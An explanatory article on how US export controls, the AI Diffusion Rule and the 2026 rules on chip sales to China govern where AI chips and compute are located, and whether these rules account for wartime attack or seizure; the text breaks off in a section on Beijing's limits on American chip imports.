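# How export controls and supply agreements decide where AI chips are located, and whether they can account for war

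## How export rules decide where an AI chip may go

Export controls are laws that set which goods may leave a country and which countries and buyers may receive them. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, meaning commercial products that also have military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, also called AI accelerators, which are processors built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The best known come from the Californian company Nvidia, whose chips include the H100 and the newer H200.

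Operators mount AI chips in servers, often eight to a server, and house the servers in data centers that supply electricity, cooling and network links. The processing capacity of a data center's chips is its compute. A large AI data center holds tens of thousands of chips, stays in one place for years and can serve customers on other continents. A government that decides where chips may go therefore largely decides where compute will be. The United States wrote most of its rules to keep compute from China. But in 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and that year the United States eased chip exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Whether such rules could also account for war depends on what they measure and whom they bind.

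The US export rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers" to a new user or use within a foreign country. When the EAR require a license, the shipper must first get BIS's permission, which often comes with conditions.

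### American law and chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, mostly in Taiwan. A chip can therefore go from the factory to a buyer in Riyadh without entering the United States. The United States can still restrict that shipment because advanced chipmaking depends on a few suppliers, several of them American. Cadence and Synopsys sell the software engineers use to lay out chips. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell machines that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers. Without this software and these machines, a factory would struggle to make a leading AI chip.

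The foreign direct product rule uses this dependence to extend American jurisdiction to chips made abroad. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, counts more than a dozen versions of the rule, each for particular items, countries or parties. The version for AI chips sets three conditions. First, the chip must be the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, it must be powerful enough to fall under the controls on AI chips. Third, the rule must cover its destination or recipient. If a chip meets all three, it is subject to the EAR, and a shipper in Taiwan needs a license in the same cases as a shipper in California.

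The weak point in these rules is that a contract manufacturer works from a customer's design and may have no way to tell how fast the finished chip will run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first responded in 2023 with a warning sign that a factory can check for itself: more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors and such memory. A January 2025 rule went further (BIS, 2026). It presumes that certain advanced logic chips fall under the strictest AI chip entry unless the factory or packaging company overcomes that presumption, for instance by showing that BIS has approved the designer.

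### Measuring the chip

Before shipping hardware, a company must determine what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will use it for.

The answer to the first is a code on the Commerce Control List. AI chips have the code 3A090 and computers containing them 4A090, while other products with such chips inside, network equipment for example, fall under special ".z" paragraphs of their own entries. What puts a chip into 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance (TPP), for which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

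TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the product to a third, which is the basic step of AI arithmetic. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts that step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

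The fastest version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 494.5 MacTOPS. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. Using Nvidia's advertised speeds may double the result, because they often rely on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. BIS counts only the speed without it.

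A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's advanced logic circuits. The 2023 rule combines the two:

| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a, first route | 4,800 or more | any |
| .a, second route | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b, first route | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| .b, second route | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

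The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Density matters for smaller chips. If a designer cut the H100 into four equal parts and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the threshold, and a buyer could wire them back together. But each part would have a quarter of the performance on a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19 and it would still fall under 3A090.a. The entry does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers, so most gaming hardware is exempt.

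The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took two attempts to set the thresholds. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued that October, introduced controls on advanced chips and the computers containing them, and on items for supercomputers in China, citing China's use of civilian technology to modernize its military. BIS gave little notice because, it later explained, a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and could still be sold legally in China. The October 2023 rule replaced the link-speed test with thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. It also extended the chip license requirement beyond China and Macau to some forty countries,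 including Gulf states.

### Country Groups and the Gulf

The EAR sort countries into lettered and numbered groups. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*, exporters normally check a separate table, the Commerce Country Chart, to see whether they need a license, and use the groups mainly to see whether an exception applies. But for AI chips, BIS wrote the groups directly into the license requirement, and four of them matter most.

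- **A:5** holds the most favored partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. A shorter list, A:6, includes Israel, Singapore and Taiwan.
- **D:1** marks countries of national security concern, Russia and Vietnam among them.
- **D:4** marks countries of concern over missile technology.
- **D:5** lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS takes it from the State Department, whose own list prevails if the two differ.

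A country can be in several groups at once. From November 17, 2023, AI chips needed a license for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6.

The Gulf states had already been in D:4 for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011), published eleven years before the first AI chip controls, marks the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons. BIS reused a list made for another purpose that included these six monarchies, so no official had to decide that data centers in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh were a special problem. In BIS's current *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the UAE is no longer in Group D and appears in Group A, while the other five remain in Group D.

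D:4 concerns missiles that a country might build or help others build, not missiles that might hit it. Israel is in D:4 and within range of Iranian missiles, but the 2023 rule required no license for chips going there because Israel is also in A:6. The legal heading for the AI chip controls, "regional stability", likewise concerns the strength of the recipient's forces rather than the safety of the hardware. eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, part of the government's running text of the regulations, sets the general test under that heading, which is whether an export could add to a country's military capabilities in a way that upsets the military balance of a region.

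### Recipients and uses

Since November 2023, sending AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country has required a license, wherever the company itself operates. This headquarters test stops a Chinese company from getting around destination-based rules by opening a subsidiary in a country outside Group D and buying chips there. The 2023 rule gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a data center in a third country.

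Some exporters later doubted that the test was still in force. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set worldwide licensing requirements and limits by country, had moved the test to a different section of the EAR, and in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, 2026, confirmed that the test predates the AI Diffusion Rule and that BIS still enforces it. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the test covers both bare chips and products that contain them, such as servers.

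BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organizations that need a license for some or all American goods. Shipping those goods to them without a license is a violation even if the exporter did not know they were listed. In September 2025 BIS applied the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended that change in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. The suspension does not weaken the headquarters test for AI chips, because that test has always followed ownership up to the ultimate parent.

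The intended use of an item can require a license even when neither the destination nor the recipient does. For example, exporters need a license if they know that an item will go into a supercomputer in a D:5 country, or will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction there. Supercomputers are hard to distinguish from large data centers, and in 2023 BIS asked for comments on whether its definition of a supercomputer would increasingly cover ordinary commercial sites.

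Much depends on what counts as "knowing". According to Morgan Lewis, the EAR's definition covers actual knowledge, "reason to know" and awareness of a "high probability". In July 2025 an exporter agreed to pay $140 million in the first settlement based on that wider meaning. Sellers therefore have to look for warning signs. BIS has published lists of these, which include a customer that will not disclose where its parent is based and a data center without the power and cooling to run what it has ordered. BIS also advises extra scrutiny of data centers with ten megawatts or more of power for advanced chips. That is enough for about 7,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the server and cooling.

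General Prohibition 10, a catch-all clause of the EAR, is one of the few parts of the system that still apply to chips after they are sold. It forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. This covers a bank that lends against the chips and a contractor that repairs them. But the clause depends on a violation of the export rules, so a missile strike on a site in a war zone does not trigger it.

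### How BIS decides an application

Some shipments that would need a license can go ahead without one under a license exception, a standing permission with conditions. The 2023 rule created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which a seller tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in advance and may ship if BIS does not object. It covers the less powerful data center chips of 3A090.b and powerful chips not meant for data centers, such as the processor in Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. In April 2024 BIS split off a second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which requires no advance notice. Neither exception covers an H100.

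For everything else, exporters must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license, and the outcome depends heavily on the review standard. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they have a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. In case-by-case review, they presume neither outcome and weigh the facts of each transaction against the criteria in the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license, but a trade that had been almost entirely closed became possible.

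Destination and recipient together set the standard. This is how the October 2023 rule treated AI chips that qualified for no exception:

| Destination | Recipient with no parent in D:5 or Macau | Recipient with headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |
|---|---|---|
| D:5 country or Macau | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5, A:5 and A:6 (Saudi Arabia, UAE) | License, presumption of approval | License, presumption of denial |
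| Any other country (Germany, Malaysia) | No license | License, presumption of denial |

Under the rules, then, a Saudi company had a good chance of getting a license, but the US government could bargain while the company waited for a decision. Morgan Lewis notes that when the Trump administration announced chip authorizations for certain Middle Eastern countries, it made the licenses subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". A buyer in Germany never faced such terms because it didn't need a license. A license condition would be the obvious way for the US government to require blast protection or a backup site abroad, but it could do this only where a license is required.

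The table is close to current law again. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that a rule of November 19, 2026 formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the license requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5. The same rule added Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk of diversion, the movement of chips to places or users the rules do not allow. It also kept the worldwide reach that the foreign direct product rule for AI chips had gained in the meantime.

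### Where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it

Most goods are used by whoever has them, but chips in a data center can be used by someone else. They can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and serve a customer in a third, and a rule that covers the location, the owner or the customer may not cover the other two.

Under the 2023 rule, a Malaysian company could import H100s without a license because Malaysia was outside Group D. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could not, because of the headquarters test. But the license requirements for chips did not stop that subsidiary, or its parent in China, from renting the Malaysian company's H100s over the internet. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity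 through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. An export meant moving hardware, software or technology, and a customer who rents time on a chip receives none of these. The data center's operator still had to comply with the controls on military and weapons uses, but ordinary commercial rental was unrestricted.

The November 2026 rule narrows the gap by requiring a license for chips that will supply large amounts of compute to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", and it is one for the purpose of keeping compute from China.

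In a war, a missile hits chips regardless of who owns or rents them, and an occupying army can seize them without going through the licensing process for in-country transfers. A remote customer may be thousands of miles away and lose only the service. The rules about owners and users, which BIS has refined since 2023, do little to address these risks. The list of destinations, the oldest and crudest part of the system, bears on them most directly.

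## The AI Diffusion Rule and its limits on compute by country

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 turned the US government's list of export destinations into a plan for where the world's AI chips should go. It capped the amount of compute for most countries and limited the share of its chips that a large cloud company could keep abroad. BIS never enforced these limits, but they are still the most explicit case of export law written to distribute compute by location.

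### Approving a data center by name

The rule extended a program that BIS had created three months earlier for individual data centers. For years BIS had let certain companies in China and India, called validated end users (VEUs), receive controlled goods without a license for each shipment. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened a version of this status to data centers in countries where AI chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo.

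An operator had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, disclose its ties to companies under US sanctions, and state how much compute each planned use would need. It also had to describe its physical security, such as round-the-clock monitoring at each site, and its controls on who could log in to the machines. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments judged the application together and considered whether the host government had given assurances about how the chips would be used. An approved operator had to report its chips and customers twice a year and admit US inspectors on request.

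BIS approved both the operator and its facility. The operator could use the chips only at that facility, and could move them within the country only to another of its sites that BIS had approved. BIS expected ten applications and said it would tailor each operator's conditions to "the national security and foreign policy risks presented". That wording is broad enough to cover a risk of attack, but BIS's examples were about people working for countries of concern, inspections, and limits on the compute those countries could obtain.

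### Three tiers of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send powerful AI chips anywhere in the world. It relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries, soon known as tiers.

- **The top tier** was the United States and eighteen partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven countries in western and northern Europe.
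- **The middle tier** was most of the world, including Poland, Israel, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.
- **The bottom tier** was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, where BIS kept its presumption of denial.

Buyers outside the bottom tier had five main ways to obtain chips. The rule's limits are in TPP, and the last column converts them to H100 equivalents at roughly 15,800 TPP per H100.

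| Route | Who could use it | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for allies | Companies based and operating in the top tier | None | No limit |
| Small orders | Any buyer with no parent in D:5 or Macau | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 |
| Individual license | Buyers in a middle-tier country | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 through 2027 | About 50,000 |
| National VEU | A vetted company, in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
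| Universal VEU | A vetted company from the top tier | Shares of the company's own compute | Depends on the company |

Under the country cap, the Bureau of Industry and Security would presume approval of license applications until the chips it had licensed for a country since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP (total processing performance). After that, it would refuse them. The United States could raise the cap by up to 100% for a country whose government gave it suitable assurances.

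Small orders did not count toward a country's cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips and a buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that many H100s need about 2.4 megawatts, the power of a modest data center. The yearly limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent, so a company could not raise it by ordering through subsidiaries.

To get National VEU status, a company had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced network equipment from its supply chain, accept audits, and show that it could verify its chips had not left the country. Its government also needed an arrangement with the US government. The company then received its own allowance, separate from the country's, which by 2027 would have been more than six times the basic cap for the whole country. The low cap was therefore partly a way to make companies apply for vetting.

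### A cloud company with one million H100s

Universal VEU status was for companies like Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Once approved, a company could build data centers in any country outside D:5 and Macau without a license for each one, provided its chips stayed within certain proportions. These proportions were calculated using the total TPP of the powerful AI chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

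Suppose a US cloud company owns one million H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the same total TPP as a million H100s.

| Limit in the rule | What it allows this company |
|---|---|
| No more than 50% outside the United States | At least 500,000 in the United States, up to 500,000 abroad |
| No more than 25% outside the top tier | Up to 250,000 in all middle-tier countries together |
| No more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier | Up to 70,000 in the UAE, for example |

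To put as much compute as possible in the middle tier, the company keeps 500,000 chips at home and puts 250,000 in allied countries such as Germany and Japan, which leaves 250,000. Three middle-tier countries can take only 210,000 of these, so the company needs a fourth for the last 40,000. It could also put all 500,000 foreign chips in a single allied country, since the 7% limit did not apply to allied countries.

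The limits also restricted how companies could expand. A company at the 7% limit in the UAE would have to add 93,000 chips elsewhere to add 7,000 there. A company at the 25% limit would have to add three chips in the top tier for every chip it added in the middle tier.

The 70,000 chips allowed in one country would draw nearly 100 megawatts and exceed that country's basic cap of 50,000. The rule allowed this because chips sent to universal VEUs did not count against country caps, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Five companies of this size could have put 350,000 chips in the UAE. The 7% limit capped the share of a company's compute that could be in one country, but not the total American-owned compute that country could accumulate.

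### The reasoning behind the shares

BIS had been licensing chips for the Gulf since 2023, and the process was slow. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) traces the new rule to G42, an Emirati technology company. After months of negotiation, G42 sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. Officials liked the result but doubted they could repeat the process for every country and deal. They wanted standard terms, with American cloud companies controlling access to compute in countries that the US did not fully trust.

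Those companies build where electricity is cheap and permits come quickly, so general permission could have let them move American compute to countries that were neither democracies nor allies. Officials set the shares to prevent this. Another clause barred VEUs from training the most advanced closed models outside the top tier without BIS's authorization, although they could run models for customers there.

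The percentages were close to existing practice. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites industry data showing that more than half of AI data center capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in the top tier. For the industry as a whole, the percentages would therefore have kept the current distribution in place as total capacity grew. CSIS thinks the country caps were also meant to reduce the spare compute around the world that might reach China.

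### Objections and replies

Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than in the United States, according to Fortune (2025), and had lobbied against the rule along with Microsoft and Oracle. On the day the rule was published, Nvidia called it "sweeping overreach" that would squander America's technological lead and restrict hardware already found in gaming PCs. The rule kept an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers, so the complaint about gaming PCs was weak. Nvidia's warning about America's lead was more serious, because it rested on a prediction that buyers would turn to China.

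Oracle called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea". It had reason to object, because the rule let a cloud company place at most 7% of its computing power in any one middle-tier country, and a percentage limit most restricts a smaller company with one large foreign project. A company with 200,000 H100-equivalents could place only 14,000 in such a country, while one with a million could place 70,000. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS judged that this would probably put it over the limit.

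Malaysia also illustrates BIS's concern. Its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of that.

Allies objected to their ranking. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members and seventeen of the European Union's 27 were in the middle tier. A company could install any number of chips in Germany, but the same chips might count against a national cap in Poland. The European Commission complained that this divided the EU's single market. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent their placement "bitterly", and warned that middle-tier countries might slowly build an alternative to American technology with the help of open Chinese models.

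The caps would also have become more restrictive over time, because they limited total processing performance and newer chips are faster. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s have the same total processing performance as about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300s. A cap that looked generous in January 2025 would have allowed only a medium-sized cluster of new chips by 2027.

Not every middle-tier country stood to lose from the rule. Saudi Arabia and the UAE already needed licenses for AI chips, and the rule let them place small orders without one and set out a public process for getting large orders approved.

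The main reply to the prediction about China was that China had few chips to sell. Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security made this case in a podcast, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Heim put Huawei's best AI chip at least four years behind Nvidia's. He also checked a database of AI models and found that two of the 250 with known hardware had used Huawei chips. Carnegie reported that US officials took a similar view, reasoning that China would not export many advanced chips while it was still smuggling in foreign ones for itself. This was good evidence about early 2025 but weaker evidence about 2027, and Heim wanted someone to repeat the check every year.

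Egan conceded that the rule would damage trust in American technology, but she thought few countries would pay for an alternative. She compared the problem to critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had complained for years about relying on China without changing their suppliers much. Both speakers also valued the rule's openness, because companies could now read the requirements in advance, whereas officials had previously negotiated license conditions in private. Anthropic, the American AI developer, supported the framework in a submission to the government as a way to keep powerful AI infrastructure out of China's reach.

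### Withdrawal

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, BIS announced that the Commerce Department had begun to rescind it (Akin, 2025). BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The replacement was to be "much simpler". The law firm Steptoe saw the administration turning to deals with individual governments and warned that a patchwork of such deals could make it easier to divert chips to China.

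The formal notice took eighteen months, and the rule's text stayed in the EAR meanwhile. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the worldwide license requirement and most of the rest of the framework, and said that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

No country ever reached its cap, and no company had to move a chip to satisfy the 7% limit, so it remains unknown whether buyers would have gone to Huawei or whether less compute would have reached China. The rule does show that officials can write limits on the location of compute into ordinary export regulations, using a unit that lets them add up different chips, a quota for each country and a ceiling on each company's share. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the rescission left the underlying legal authority intact, so officials could write such limits again without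 a new law. The reaction to the rule suggests that the hard part is political, because any such rule has to rank friendly countries in public and the companies that lose sales will fight it.

### Attack and seizure in the text of the rule

A country's exposure to attack appears to have played no part in which tier it was placed in. The regulation lists the eighteen partners without giving criteria for choosing them. When the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the rule, it warned that hostile actors could use AI for purposes such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Heim said he could not speak to how officials had picked the countries. Egan thought they looked for sound domestic export controls and strategic alignment with the United States, and CSIS added the risk of diversion as another factor.

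The list supports that reading. Taiwan, which China threatens to take by force, was in the top tier, so the company with a million chips could have put 500,000 of them there. South Korea, within range of North Korean artillery, was also in the top tier. So was Finland, which has a long border with Russia, while Portugal, at the far end of Europe, was in the middle tier.

The 7% limit would still have given some accidental protection, because a universal VEU could have lost at most 7% of its compute in a war confined to one middle-tier country. But the rule would not have stopped the company from rebuilding on the same site. For national VEUs, it explicitly excluded lost or damaged chips from the allowance, so a company whose data center burned down in an air raid could have imported replacements for the same address.

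Moving chips out of danger would have been slow. A universal VEU had to notify BIS 60 days before using its authorization to transfer chips between countries, and 180 days before using it for a data center at a new location. Moving chips to a top-tier country could have been quicker, because the exception for allies required no such wait.

Only the security requirements for individual data centers came close to addressing war. Every VEU had to have procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips". It also had to assess an adversary's ability and intention to damage its assets, how likely an attack was and what the loss would cost. An operator in Abu Dhabi could hardly have made an honest assessment without considering Iranian missiles. However, the rule did not say what should happen if the risk was high. The physical measures it prescribed, such as server rooms without windows and either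 guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response, would keep out thieves and spies. Operators had until January 15, 2026 to meet these requirements, but BIS abandoned the rule eight months before that deadline.

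## Selling chips to China on conditions, and supply rules that favor American buyers

The AI Diffusion Rule kept BIS's presumption of denial for AI chips going to China, but BIS relaxed that policy a year later. On December 8, 2025, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The BIS rule that carried this out took effect on January 15, 2026. It attaches more conditions to a sale than earlier chip rules did, including that the sale must not make buyers in the United States wait longer for their own chips.

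### Which chips qualify

The Bureau of Industry and Security set two ceilings. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000, and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory chips, must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth matters because a chip running a large language model spends much of its time fetching data from memory. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and very fast memory can therefore be more useful than one would expect from its TPP.

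| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The ceilings are just above the MI325X's specifications. BIS also limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit just under the ceilings, as it had with the H800.

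A chip below both ceilings gets case-by-case review only if the exporter supplies many certifications and the buyer will use the chip in China or Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia, even though the controls are meant to keep compute out of China.

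### The volume cap, the tests and the customer checks

The cap on volume is a ratio:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there

Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may total at most half of its shipments to American customers for use in the United States. Both totals cover a single product, from its first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the export application. If Nvidia has shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers for domestic use, it may send up to 400,000 to China and Macau in total. If it ships another 100,000 for domestic use, the limit rises to 450,000. An H200 that Microsoft installs in Abu Dhabi does not count toward the American total.

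The cap limits China's stock of a given chip to half the American stock, however large both become, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule set fixed quotas. Each product has its own allowance, so AMD's sales do not reduce Nvidia's. The count includes every shipment since the first, so a chip's allowance does not shrink when Americans mostly stop buying it. A version made only for China would have an allowance of zero.

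Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the license application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and earn nothing from the sale beyond its fee. It checks total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, the speed of the chip's links to other chips, and the amount of memory in the package. It can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. The test would catch a mislabeled Blackwell chip, but it does not affect what happens to the chips after they arrive.

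The customer checks require the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and to obtain the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers. The exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out its chips, it may not give the weights (the learned numbers) of models trained on them to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security, but the rule sets no standard for it.

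BIS promises to check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". It can plausibly check the American paperwork, such as shipment records and laboratory results, but it has few ways to find out who is logged in to a data center in Beijing. Its main sanction is to refuse the next license.

### How the tariff routes chips through the United States

The January rule effectively bars direct shipments of chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to China. BIS reviews exports to China case by case only if they ship from the United States, and shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial (Covington, 2026). Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to go through the United States first.

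The chips incur a 25% tariff when they arrive in the United States. President Trump imposed it on January 14, 2026 in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), after an investigation into whether chip imports threaten national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the tariff has the same performance thresholds as the export rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why a fee on sales to China became a tariff on imports.

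According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff falls on chips that are not intended for use in the United States. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists American data centers and repairs among the exempt uses, and Supply Chain Dive adds research and development and consumer products outside data centers. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but EY (2026) reports that this tariff allows no such refund, so exporters cannot recover it on chips they send on to China.

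So an H200 for a data center in Texas enters free of this tariff, and one for Germany can fly directly from Taiwan without passing through American customs. One for Shanghai must enter the United States and leave again, so the importer owes $5,000 on a declared value of $20,000. The proclamation applies to imports from all countries, but in practice the tariff falls mostly on chips sold to China.

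### Who gets to buy first

When AI chips are scarce, selling a chip to one buyer makes another wait. A rule about which buyers are supplied first therefore influences where compute goes, even if it sets no quota for any country.

The January rule contains such a provision. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new order for any of its advanced chips from customers in the United States for use there. It must also certify that the exports will not take factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for American users. The second promise matters for Nvidia because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related production processes, so an order for one can take up capacity that could have gone to the other.

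The protection depends on where the chips will be used, so an American cloud company waiting for chips for a site in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi isn't covered. It also depends on the seller's word about what Nvidia and TSMC would have produced for Americans without Chinese orders, which is much harder for BIS to check than a backlog of orders.

The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced in 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included a version in its defense bill that year. Nvidia opposed the measure, saying the company never deprived American customers to serve others. Negotiators left it out of the final law in December 2025.

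Congress has since moved from giving American buyers priority toward banning sales to China. In July 2026, Banks got a different bill, the AI Overwatch Act, into the Senate's next defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By December 8, the House's defense bill included it along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass all three within days. The GAIN AI Act is not among the three.

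The BIS ceiling already excludes Blackwell chips from case-by-case review, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop an administration from raising the ceiling in a trade negotiation. A priority rule has less effect in ordinary times, since it stops mattering once supply catches up with demand. It would matter most in a sudden shortage, for example if a war cut off production in Taiwan. Even then, the January rule would put American users ahead of buyers in China but not those in Germany or Japan.

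### Beijing's limits on American chips, and Washington's warning about Huawei's

China can block imports of chips that the US has licensed for export. In November 2025, the press reported that Chinese authorities had issued guidance telling new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete reportedly had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Private companies have had more freedom to buy foreign chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July 2026 report in The Information that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other firms that Beijing could approve small purchases of H200s for training models. According to that report, the approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted the companies to favor Chinese processors for inference (running finished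 models).

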